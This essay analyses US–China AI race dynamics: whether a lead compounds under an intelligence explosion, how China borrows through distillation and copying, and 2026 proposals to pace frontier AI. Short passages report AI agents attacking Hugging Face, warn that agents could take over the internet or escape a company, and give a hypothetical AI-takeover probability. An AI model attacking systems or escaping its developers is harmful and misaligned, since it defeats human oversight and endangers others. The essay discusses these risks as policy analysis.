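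Suppose China stays six months behind the United States while both countries' progress becomes ten times as fast. The gap in capability would grow from six months to five years of progress at today's pace. Ord warns that such a speed-up, which would achieve a decade of human-only progress each year, makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains the difference in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* by comparing the rivals to two identical cars joining a motorway. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind.

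The review corrects an earlier essay, Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which argued that a lead of between a few months and three years could be decisive even if AI progress sped up gradually. The essay mistakenly treated a stock of secret discoveries as a fixed lead in time. If everybody makes discoveries ten times as fast, rivals need only a tenth of the time to find those secrets themselves. Ideas that everyone can use speed up both the leader and its rivals, which shortens the leader's lead in time.

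In each row of the table, the leader starts six months ahead and suddenly becomes ten times as fast.

| What happens to the follower | Lag after a year | Gap in capability, measured in today's progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It speeds up at the same moment, because both use the same new ideas | 18 days | 6 months |
| It speeds up six months after the leader | 6 months | 5 years |
| It never speeds up | 11 months | 9.5 years |

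The first row fits an industry in which most advances come from published papers and shared tools. The other two rows are more realistic for a software-driven intelligence explosion, because the leader's own AI researchers would make most of the discoveries and rivals might learn of them late or never.

The gap grows further if progress keeps accelerating. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the leader's software before full automation is about 2.5 times as good as that of a rival six months behind. If the rival has the same compute and follows the same path six months later, the leader's software is about 50 times as good by the end of the ninth doubling.

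### Bostrom's argument and Christiano's reply

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether one project could pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace (2014) summarises the argument in *Superintelligence 7*. In several past technological races, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A lead of that length could be decisive if AI improved quickly enough. When the leader reached superintelligence, a second project might already have begun its own rapid improvement but still be far less capable.

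Bostrom thought the size of the gap would also depend on how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulated or seized the leading project, and how hard it was to stay ahead. The winner could then form what he calls a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems.

In the same summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, arguing that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

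This objection is much stronger against a company taking over the world than against a superpower doing so. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that even a small lead in automated AI research eventually becomes insurmountable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander accepts that a sudden explosion could turn a six-month Chinese lead into fusion power and starships overnight. He doubts this will happen, because compute is often the limiting resource.

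### How the feedback changes the gap

Whether a lead in capability grows depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. Ord works out how capability grows under different kinds of feedback. The table applies his equations to two countries that differ only in that one starts with AI twice as capable as the other's. A stands for capability.

| Speed of improvement is proportional to | Type of growth | What happens to the 2:1 lead |
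| --- | --- | --- |
| √A | Quadratic | Shrinks towards 1:1 |
| A | Exponential | Stays at 2:1 |
| A × log A | Double exponential | Grows without limit, but never becomes infinite |
| A² | Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite by a fixed date |

The lag in time stays the same in every row, because the follower moves along the leader's path. The lead in capability grows only if the speed of improvement rises more than proportionally with capability, which in Chan and colleagues' equation means r is above 1. If r is below 1, the follower gradually closes the capability gap.

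Ord thinks the third row is plausible if more capable AI means more researchers and each researcher also learns a little from the others. It would matter little to a rival whether the leader's growth was of this kind or hyperbolic, because the rival's relative position would get worse either way.

How much a lag matters also depends on Ord's generation time, the length of one round of improvement. A country that is six months behind has missed two rounds if each takes three months, or 13 if each takes two weeks. If each round doubles capability, the leader would be four times as capable in the first case and about 8,000 times as capable in the second.

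Rounds can't get shorter for ever. Replacing the machines that print chips takes decades, a better way to train a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks an explosion might therefore go through several phases:

- People do the research, and capability grows at a steady percentage rate.
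- AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises.
- The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth continues at a fast but steady rate.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A leader's advantage would grow most while the rounds were getting shorter. Once both countries' rounds had reached the minimum length, the ratio between the two countries would stop growing, and the follower would catch up near the ceiling. But Ord points out that an explosion could stall well below the limits of intelligence because of its training data, its basic design or the system it started from. Two countries using different methods might therefore stop at different levels, and the follower could end up ahead.

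Sharing ideas can also make an intelligence explosion more likely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates a "reproduction number" for AI research, by analogy with the spread of a disease. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. For example, suppose two countries each have a number of 0.8 on their own and gain 0.3 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have a number of 1.1 and could.

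The length of the research cycle limits the speed here too. In Burtsev's model, each cycle can multiply a small gain by at most the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and two cycles a year, the gain can grow by at most 21% a year, however much effort researchers put in.

Burtsev compares a group of secretive laboratories with an open network that puts in 20% less effort. The secretive group takes about six years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the network takes less than three. Burtsev chose the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, but they show how a country that cut itself off to protect its lead could slow its own progress as well as its rivals'.

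### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how a country could become dominant through economic growth. In recent history, the largest economies have grown roughly exponentially, so their relative sizes stay the same if they grow at equal rates. With AI that could do both mental and physical work, a country could turn output directly into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth could keep accelerating. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect this.

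He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

- Y(t) is a country's output at time t.
- Y0 is its output at the start.
- k is the strength of the feedback.

Under this equation, each country's growth rate is k times its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. The table follows two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1. The years assume that the larger economy initially grows at 10% a year.

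| Time | Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2:1 |
| 0.2/k | 4 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7:1 |
| 0.4/k | 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6:1 |
| 0.45/k | 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11:1 |
| 0.49/k | 9.8 | 100 | 2.0 | 51:1 |

The smaller economy stays ten years behind, reaching the larger one's starting output of 2 in year 10. By then, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so something would have to slow its growth earlier. Even in the last row, the larger economy would have to double in about five weeks. Davidson thinks labour and physical equipment might eventually double within weeks, but nobody has shown that factories and power stations can.

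Davidson then considers four objections.

Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy, so the biggest trading bloc grows fastest. If the United States had 25% of world output and the countries producing the other 75% traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world.

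Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. An eightfold rise in a 25% share would exceed 100%, but his figure makes sense if the rise applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's. That ratio is now one-third, and eight times one-third is 8:3, or a 73% share. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they wouldn't need such a rise.

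No country is self-sufficient, so one that stopped trading would have to rebuild whole industries, such as ASML's production of chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. The United States would still have more than half of what remained, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. The United States could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

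This answer assumes that the break cuts every country's output by the same proportion. Suppose the United States produces 60% of world output, and the break cuts its output to a third of its former level but the rest of the world's only to half. The two sides would then produce the same amount, so the United States would no longer have a majority. ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers would be on the other side unless their governments joined the American bloc.

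Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that the first country's lead would grow. Followers can copy much of the technology that a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century.

Competition inside the leading country would spread technology further. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing workers in German factories to build advanced robots. American companies would compete to sell this service. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the United States richer.

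If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrow the other 49, they set a precedent, because 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25 in the same way, and so on. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first group. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Members might also accept the risk, or use AI to make commitments they couldn't break.

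He tentatively concludes that the leading country or bloc could outgrow the rest only with a well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. The most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try this.

Export controls have so far held back Chinese chipmaking much more than Chinese models, so a leading country might be able to slow the spread of factories and machines even if it couldn't keep its software secret.

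### Making a temporary lead permanent

An economy that reached the limits of technology would stop accelerating, and others could then catch up. Davidson therefore considers whether the leader could claim resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system, and keep that share after losing its technological lead.

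It is less clear that a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything. Other countries would have strong reasons to stop it, unless the first country to reach superintelligence gained a decisive advantage or could convincingly promise to leave them alone.

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. The company would need nine doublings to overtake them. If its monopoly lasted nine months, its physical capital would have to double every month, whereas Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year in the period after human-level AI. He thought the company was unlikely to outgrow the world, but later added that this becomes more plausible if a software-driven intelligence explosion comes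 first, because the company would then have far better AI to design its robots.

### A small country with a head start

Kokotajlo made a stronger claim in a comment on Davidson's essay. He wrote that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it started its intelligence explosion early enough and nobody attacked or embargoed it. He said a head start of several years would definitely be enough, and several months might be.

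His main reason was that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader made progress 100 times as fast as normal, its rivals' engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to build it. By then the product would be obsolete. He also expected spying to become less useful, because AI systems would replace the people who know the leader's secrets.

Davidson replied that copying should speed up too. A country with its own advanced AI can use it to study foreign products, and copying a finished product is easier than inventing one. But Davidson had assumed that both sides had similar AI, while Kokotajlo meant a leader with superintelligence and rivals without it.

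*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how much this disagreement matters, using a model in which a follower copies faster when it is further behind. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that a follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At a lag of six months, these figures imply that the follower gets about 80% of its progress from copying.

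Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times as fast and the follower's own research doesn't speed up at all. If copying keeps increasing with the gap, the lag eventually settles at about seven and a half months, though the gap in capability still grows to about six years of progress at today's pace. To hold the lag there, the follower would have to copy about 12 times as much each month as it does now. If people can't copy any faster than today, as Kokotajlo believes, the lag grows by almost a month every month.

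Davidson partly accepted Kokotajlo's argument. He estimated that in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. Germany might then be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI to copy American products.

But he gave two reasons why other countries might still recover. Once progress in software slowed, they would get AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps while factories and robots would still take years to build. The leader would also want help from companies such as ASML and TSMC, whose knowledge and machines would take many months to replace. Those companies could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second country instead.

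Kokotajlo doubted they could hold out. A superintelligent AI might hire away their staff, buy their suppliers' products or steal their data. He also expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry by the time its rivals had comparable AI. As an extreme case, he gave superintelligent systems a more than 5% chance of being able to develop self-replicating nanotechnology within three months, and Davidson agreed.

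His example of a small country was Israel, with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's compute. He recognized that if the United States had more than ten times as much compute, it would probably catch up quickly. He therefore had to assume that the Americans would still need six more months, which he admitted was unlikely. The claim that a small country could win is much weaker than the claim that a superpower could, because the small country needs a long lead to make up for its lack of chips.

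### What rivals might do before it is too late

Davidson leaves military intervention out of his argument, and Kokotajlo assumes that nobody attacks. This is a very generous assumption for a small country, which would have only a few large data centres and would probably depend on foreign chips.

Attacking a superpower is much more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It gives several reasons why China or the United States might not start one over AI. Leaders may think superintelligence is science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

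But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They add that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Because most of the acceleration would come near the end, a rival government might have little time to act once it was sure the acceleration would continue. It could miss its chance by waiting for proof, or act early and start a war over an acceleration that was about to fade.

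Political decisions don't speed up along with technology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the past century as if its events had happened ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

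Rivals could try sabotage before war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states could deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening each other's AI projects, with cyberattacks as a milder option than missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to racing, but warns that it could become unstable. If AI companies protected their systems so well that covert sabotage stopped working, a rival could only threaten to bomb their data centres. Aschenbrenner and Parrack want tight security to protect the American lead, but it could leave China with only the most dangerous way to stop the United States.

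The leader could use sabotage too. If it kept disrupting other countries' projects, it could turn a lead of a few months into a monopoly lasting years. Davidson called this possibility the strongest part of Kokotajlo's argument, because ASML and other suppliers would then have no second country to wait for. The threat of sabotage also gives a rival a reason to act before the leader's cyberweapons become too good.

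*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and finds that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when they are equally capable. In some cases both would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will continue. Their choices depend on the gap in capability and on how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. A growing lead could therefore reduce the temptation to cut corners but make the country behind more afraid.

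*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the danger of a preventive war by showing that it wouldn't use superior AI to dominate other countries. They would only need to believe this until they had caught up or gained some other protection. But the assurance would have to hold while American capability was growing fastest, and a later president could withdraw it.

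## What would happen if the United States slowed down or stopped

Slowing down its own AI companies would be the clearest way for the United States to show restraint, and the most direct test of whether an intelligence explosion depends on the country. Chinese companies would slow down too if they advance mainly by following American ones, but they would catch up and then move ahead if they can advance just as well alone.

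### What Chinese companies borrow

Published methods are the easiest thing to borrow. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and American and Chinese companies still build on it. The leading American companies now publish far less, but competitors can still learn from a product that an idea works, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives a follower more training data. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude. If these averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to about 32 billion tokens, or 0.3% of what OpenAI generates in a day. That is far too little for the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens, but it could help a lot in the later stages, when a model learns to reason, write code and use tools.

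Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation to advance their own research, but that it is far from the only factor. The debate intensified in July, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had brought a year of unresolved policy arguments into a single news cycle.

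The evidence on theft is mostly about how easy it would be to steal a model. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. That case didn't involve a stolen model. Parrack thinks AI companies would probably need outside help to protect their models from a hostile state.

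Hiring is harder to judge, because there are no good public figures on how many people have left American frontier companies for Chinese ones, or on what they knew. The evidence on chips is much better. Smuggled chips, mostly of American design, made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

The post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) counts less obvious kinds of borrowing too. One is the training environments that Chinese companies buy, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on. Another is the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models in their work.

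An American halt would affect these channels differently:

| What China borrows | Best evidence | Likely effect of an American halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published methods | DeepSeek matched o1's approach in four months | Old papers remain available, but fewer new ones appear |
| Model outputs | 16 million exchanges with Claude | China can still learn from existing models, but gets no better ones to learn from |
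| Experienced staff | Mostly anecdotes | American researchers with less to do may be easier to recruit |
| Stolen secrets | The Google case and weak security | There are fewer new secrets, and more time to protect old ones |
| American-designed chips | About a third of China's compute | Little changes unless export controls change too |

### What Chinese companies have invented

Chinese companies also develop important methods themselves. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced a form of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, that needs less computing power. It scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question, so the company doesn't have to train a second model to estimate how well the first should do. That year DeepSeek also found a way to compress the data that a model stores about earlier text, which otherwise takes up much of a chip's memory.

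Kyle Chan told Congress that a shortage of compute pushed Chinese companies towards such methods. Their American rivals have benefited too. According to *America First*, several techniques that Chinese companies pioneered are now central to the design of American models.

Chinese and American companies can therefore borrow from each other. If the United States stopped for a while and Chinese companies kept publishing their methods and weights, American companies could copy those methods and weights when they started again.

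### How to measure the American share

Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from the United States. *America First* proposes tracking this for every major model released outside the country. Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, shared a rough estimate after Moonshot released Kimi K3, but *America First* says it is unclear how confident Leech is in it.

A Chinese company could find out how well it would manage without distilling American models by training the same model twice, once with all its data and once without anything an American model had produced. For a fair comparison, it would have to spend as much effort replacing the missing data, for example with answers from human experts or its own models, as it had spent collecting that data. Otherwise the test would only show how much distillation contributed to that one model.

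Outsiders could run a smaller version of this experiment on an open-weight model that had completed only the first stage of training. They would train one copy on Claude's answers and another on answers from the best Chinese model, then compare the two. Researchers could also check whether Chinese progress slowed after American companies blocked large numbers of accounts. That check would be less reliable, because Chinese companies might already have collected the data they needed.

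The effects of the separate channels are harder to add up. Suppose a Chinese model scores 60 on some test, but would score 52 without distillation, 50 without smuggled chips and 35 without either. Losing distillation alone would lower the score by 8 points and losing the chips alone by 10, but losing both would lower it by 25, because distillation partly makes up for having fewer chips. Only the 25-point figure measures what an American government could achieve by cutting off both.

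Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. Chinese models trail American ones by only about three to seven months on public tests, so something other than compute must be closing much of the gap. It could be copying, in which case an American slowdown would slow China too, or it could be Chinese engineers' skill at saving compute, which would let China keep advancing without the United States.

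### Would China slow down or overtake?

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now wants the American government to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that this could work because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

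Others expect China to use the time to overtake the United States. Leavy (2026) makes the simplest version of this argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Even Bauschard, who criticises the idea of an AI race, thinks the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Chhabra told the Senate that China meaningfully lags only on compute, which is another reason to expect it to keep going. If so, Chinese companies already have the people and electricity they need, and could continue more slowly with their own chips.

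The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin also rejects the usual warning that China would refuse to slow down and would then win, calling it "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. His claim is about what China wants, whereas Kokotajlo's is about what it can do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives Graylin some support, describing how Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress, partly because of government policy. But an American halt would make the frontier easier to reach, which could change Chinese priorities.

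A simple calculation shows how much depends on China's ability to advance alone. It assumes that copying gets easier as the gap widens, like the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and that China starts six months behind:

dG/dt = u − s − (1 − s) × G/6

- G is China's lag in months, measured in progress at today's American pace.
- dG/dt is the speed at which the lag grows.
- u is the American pace, which is 1 today and 0 during a halt.
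- s is the pace China could manage with no American help, as a fraction of today's American pace.

At today's pace, China stays six months behind the United States for any value of s. The table shows what happens if the United States stops completely and China doesn't. Once China catches up, it has nothing left to copy and continues at its own pace.

| China's own pace (s) | After a two-month halt | After a one-year halt | After a five-year halt |
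| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.3 months behind | 0.8 months behind | Level |
| 0.2 | 4.2 months behind | Level | 10 months ahead |
| 0.5 | 4.2 months behind | 2 months ahead | 26 months ahead |
| 1 | 4 months behind | 6 months ahead | 54 months ahead |

Both views predict almost the same result two months into a halt, with China having narrowed the gap but not closed it, because even a country that depends entirely on copying can gain on a leader that has stopped. A short halt would therefore do little harm, but it also wouldn't show which view is right.

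If Kokotajlo is right and s is about 0.2, which is roughly what the figures in *Agreements Have a Clock* imply, then after a year China will have caught up with the United States and slowed to a fifth of today's American pace. If s is 1, China will be six months ahead by then and won't have slowed.

After five years, China is ahead in every row except the first. The piggyback argument therefore can't justify a complete five-year American halt unless China has almost no ability to advance alone. It better supports a long slowdown. In this model, the United States stays ahead as long as its pace is above s, though its lead shrinks. If s is 0.2 and American companies go half as fast as today, the lag settles at a little over two months. If s is 1 instead, China catches up after a year and is two years ahead after five.

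Parrack suggests a way to slow down without falling behind. With about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, a leading American company could cut its research compute by about 70% and still match the Chinese company's speed once their models were equally capable. He suggests that the American company use some of the freed compute for safety and security, and continue to sell AI services. He calculates that if China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that and still have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI.

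A slower pace might also lose less time than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Avoiding such setbacks could recover some of the lost time, though probably not enough to offset a slowdown lasting years.

### Why it matters when the slowdown starts

During an American slowdown, China could speed up if its government pooled companies' chips or investors spent more, or slow down if export controls tightened. Automated research would probably matter most. A Chinese company whose AI system could do all of its research would no longer need American discoveries to keep improving, although it would still have fewer chips than its American rivals.

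A halt before that point might leave Chinese companies without the system they needed, while a halt just after it could let them copy the system and continue alone. The piggyback argument is therefore much stronger for an early American slowdown than for one that begins once an intelligence explosion is visible. AI Futures Project similarly argues that if companies can't protect their models from theft, it may be better to spend the extra time at lower levels of capability.

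The type of slowdown matters too. *America First* points out that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal research as much. Chinese companies would then have less to copy, and the American lead could grow. But this would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because that would happen inside a company.

Some safety rules would reduce the American lead over China. If companies had to stop research and use all their compute to serve customers, more American AI would be available for Chinese researchers to use in their own work, through false accounts or foreign companies. A rule that made companies wait before using a new model for research could also give Chinese companies time to distil it, if customers could use the model during the wait.

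### What people proposed and tried in 2026

In June, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This showed that the government could act quickly, but it restricted access to finished models rather than the research behind them. The restriction also lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to show whether Chinese progress depends on American models.

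In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP counts more than 1,300 signatories and identifies three claims in the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and being able to pace it is a good way to address them. The signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, and preparing for one is easier to support than starting one.

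A week later AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the United States to slow its own companies:

- Stop improving frontier models for a while, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers.
- Reserve most compute for other purposes, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the companies publish.
- Let companies use AI for research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
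- Set a limit on the risk of catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors who have the same access as employees.

The group thinks the government could require a slowdown now with almost no preparation. The group would start with the simplest measures, and considers a limit on risk the best measure in principle but the hardest to run well. In an invented example, the probability of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if American companies go at full speed, but about 40% if they slow down as much as they can while staying ahead of China. In that case, a slowdown by one country would help a great deal but still leave an enormous risk.

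The debate became much more public in September. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates this shift to 8 September, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Four days later, Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. His plan had three steps: placing independent evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

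At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require them to assess risks, allow outside testing, admit independent evaluators and pace their work. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

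*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to people who worry about China: the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage that it can take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills in Congress: the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Mowshowitz agrees and supports the bills, though he hasn't read them in full.

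### How much time the measures would buy

Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into better models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of a US slowdown or stop. The figures are medians from wide ranges.

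| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland reports an estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay would have so little effect because Anthropic's other research would continue, and the company could use any new discoveries when training starts.

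A waiting period works better because it applies to every new model, which puts a minimum on Ord's generation time. A company that had to wait 60 days before using each improved model for research could hardly sustain the two-week doublings at the end of Chan and colleagues' example.

Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most or all of China's measured lag if China didn't slow down. If Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, the United States would lose much less of its lead. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China would probably be necessary.

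### How Washington and Beijing responded

American leaders mostly responded by talking about China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Reuters reports from September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies responsible for what they build, but also to stay ahead of China.

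The White House was open to some oversight. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators inside companies. Those evaluators could help enforce a slowdown later, but their presence doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI.

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry reacted to Amodei's first essay as if it were American policy, calling it further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but asks for restrictions that would slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

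Xiang points out that if the United States slows down only as much as its lead allows, and tries to increase that lead by restricting China, Chinese leaders have little reason to see the slowdown as a concession. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. That leverage helps only if China still wants an agreement. Although the experts in Qi's article objected to containment, they also called for more coordination between major economies and did not rule out a shared slowdown.

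### The September dialogue

The United States and China had already begun discussing AI safety in Beijing in May. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they planned a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said China was interested in discussing safeguards because the United States was ahead.

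Some American groups wanted the next round of the dialogue, in September, to go further. The Center for American Progress proposed in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September* (2026) that the governments agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. IFP recommended using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

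During a Chinese state visit to the United States that month, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both steps. These were the main known results, and neither government agreed to slow down. A hotline could help if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other. Accidents and criminal misuse are easier to agree on than a slowdown because both governments want to prevent them and neither has to give up an advantage.

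### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a shared slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. It is a recommendation, whereas the group wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The plan has four principles:

- Buy time by banning intelligence explosions driven by automated research.
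- Make frontier research public, including training methods and safety techniques, while keeping customers' data private.
- Let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project gets far ahead.
- Make progress reversible, so that neither country can break the agreement and use the chips it has gained in the meantime.

The last principle is necessary because the world would keep building data centres during the delay. If the agreement then failed, an intelligence explosion could be much faster than one today. The plan would therefore either give each country kill switches that could destroy the other's new data centres, or have each country build its own where the other could destroy them without starting a war. For instance, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

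According to the plan, about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Inspectors would check what those sites were doing. By the plan's estimate, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The remaining 1% would have been about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to run more than two million AI researchers at the rate that Chan and colleagues' estimate implies. Its owners are scattered, so a government would first have to gather the chips in secret. Kokotajlo thinks a hidden project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. But a hidden project could read everything the open ones published, and it would need fewer chips as software improved.

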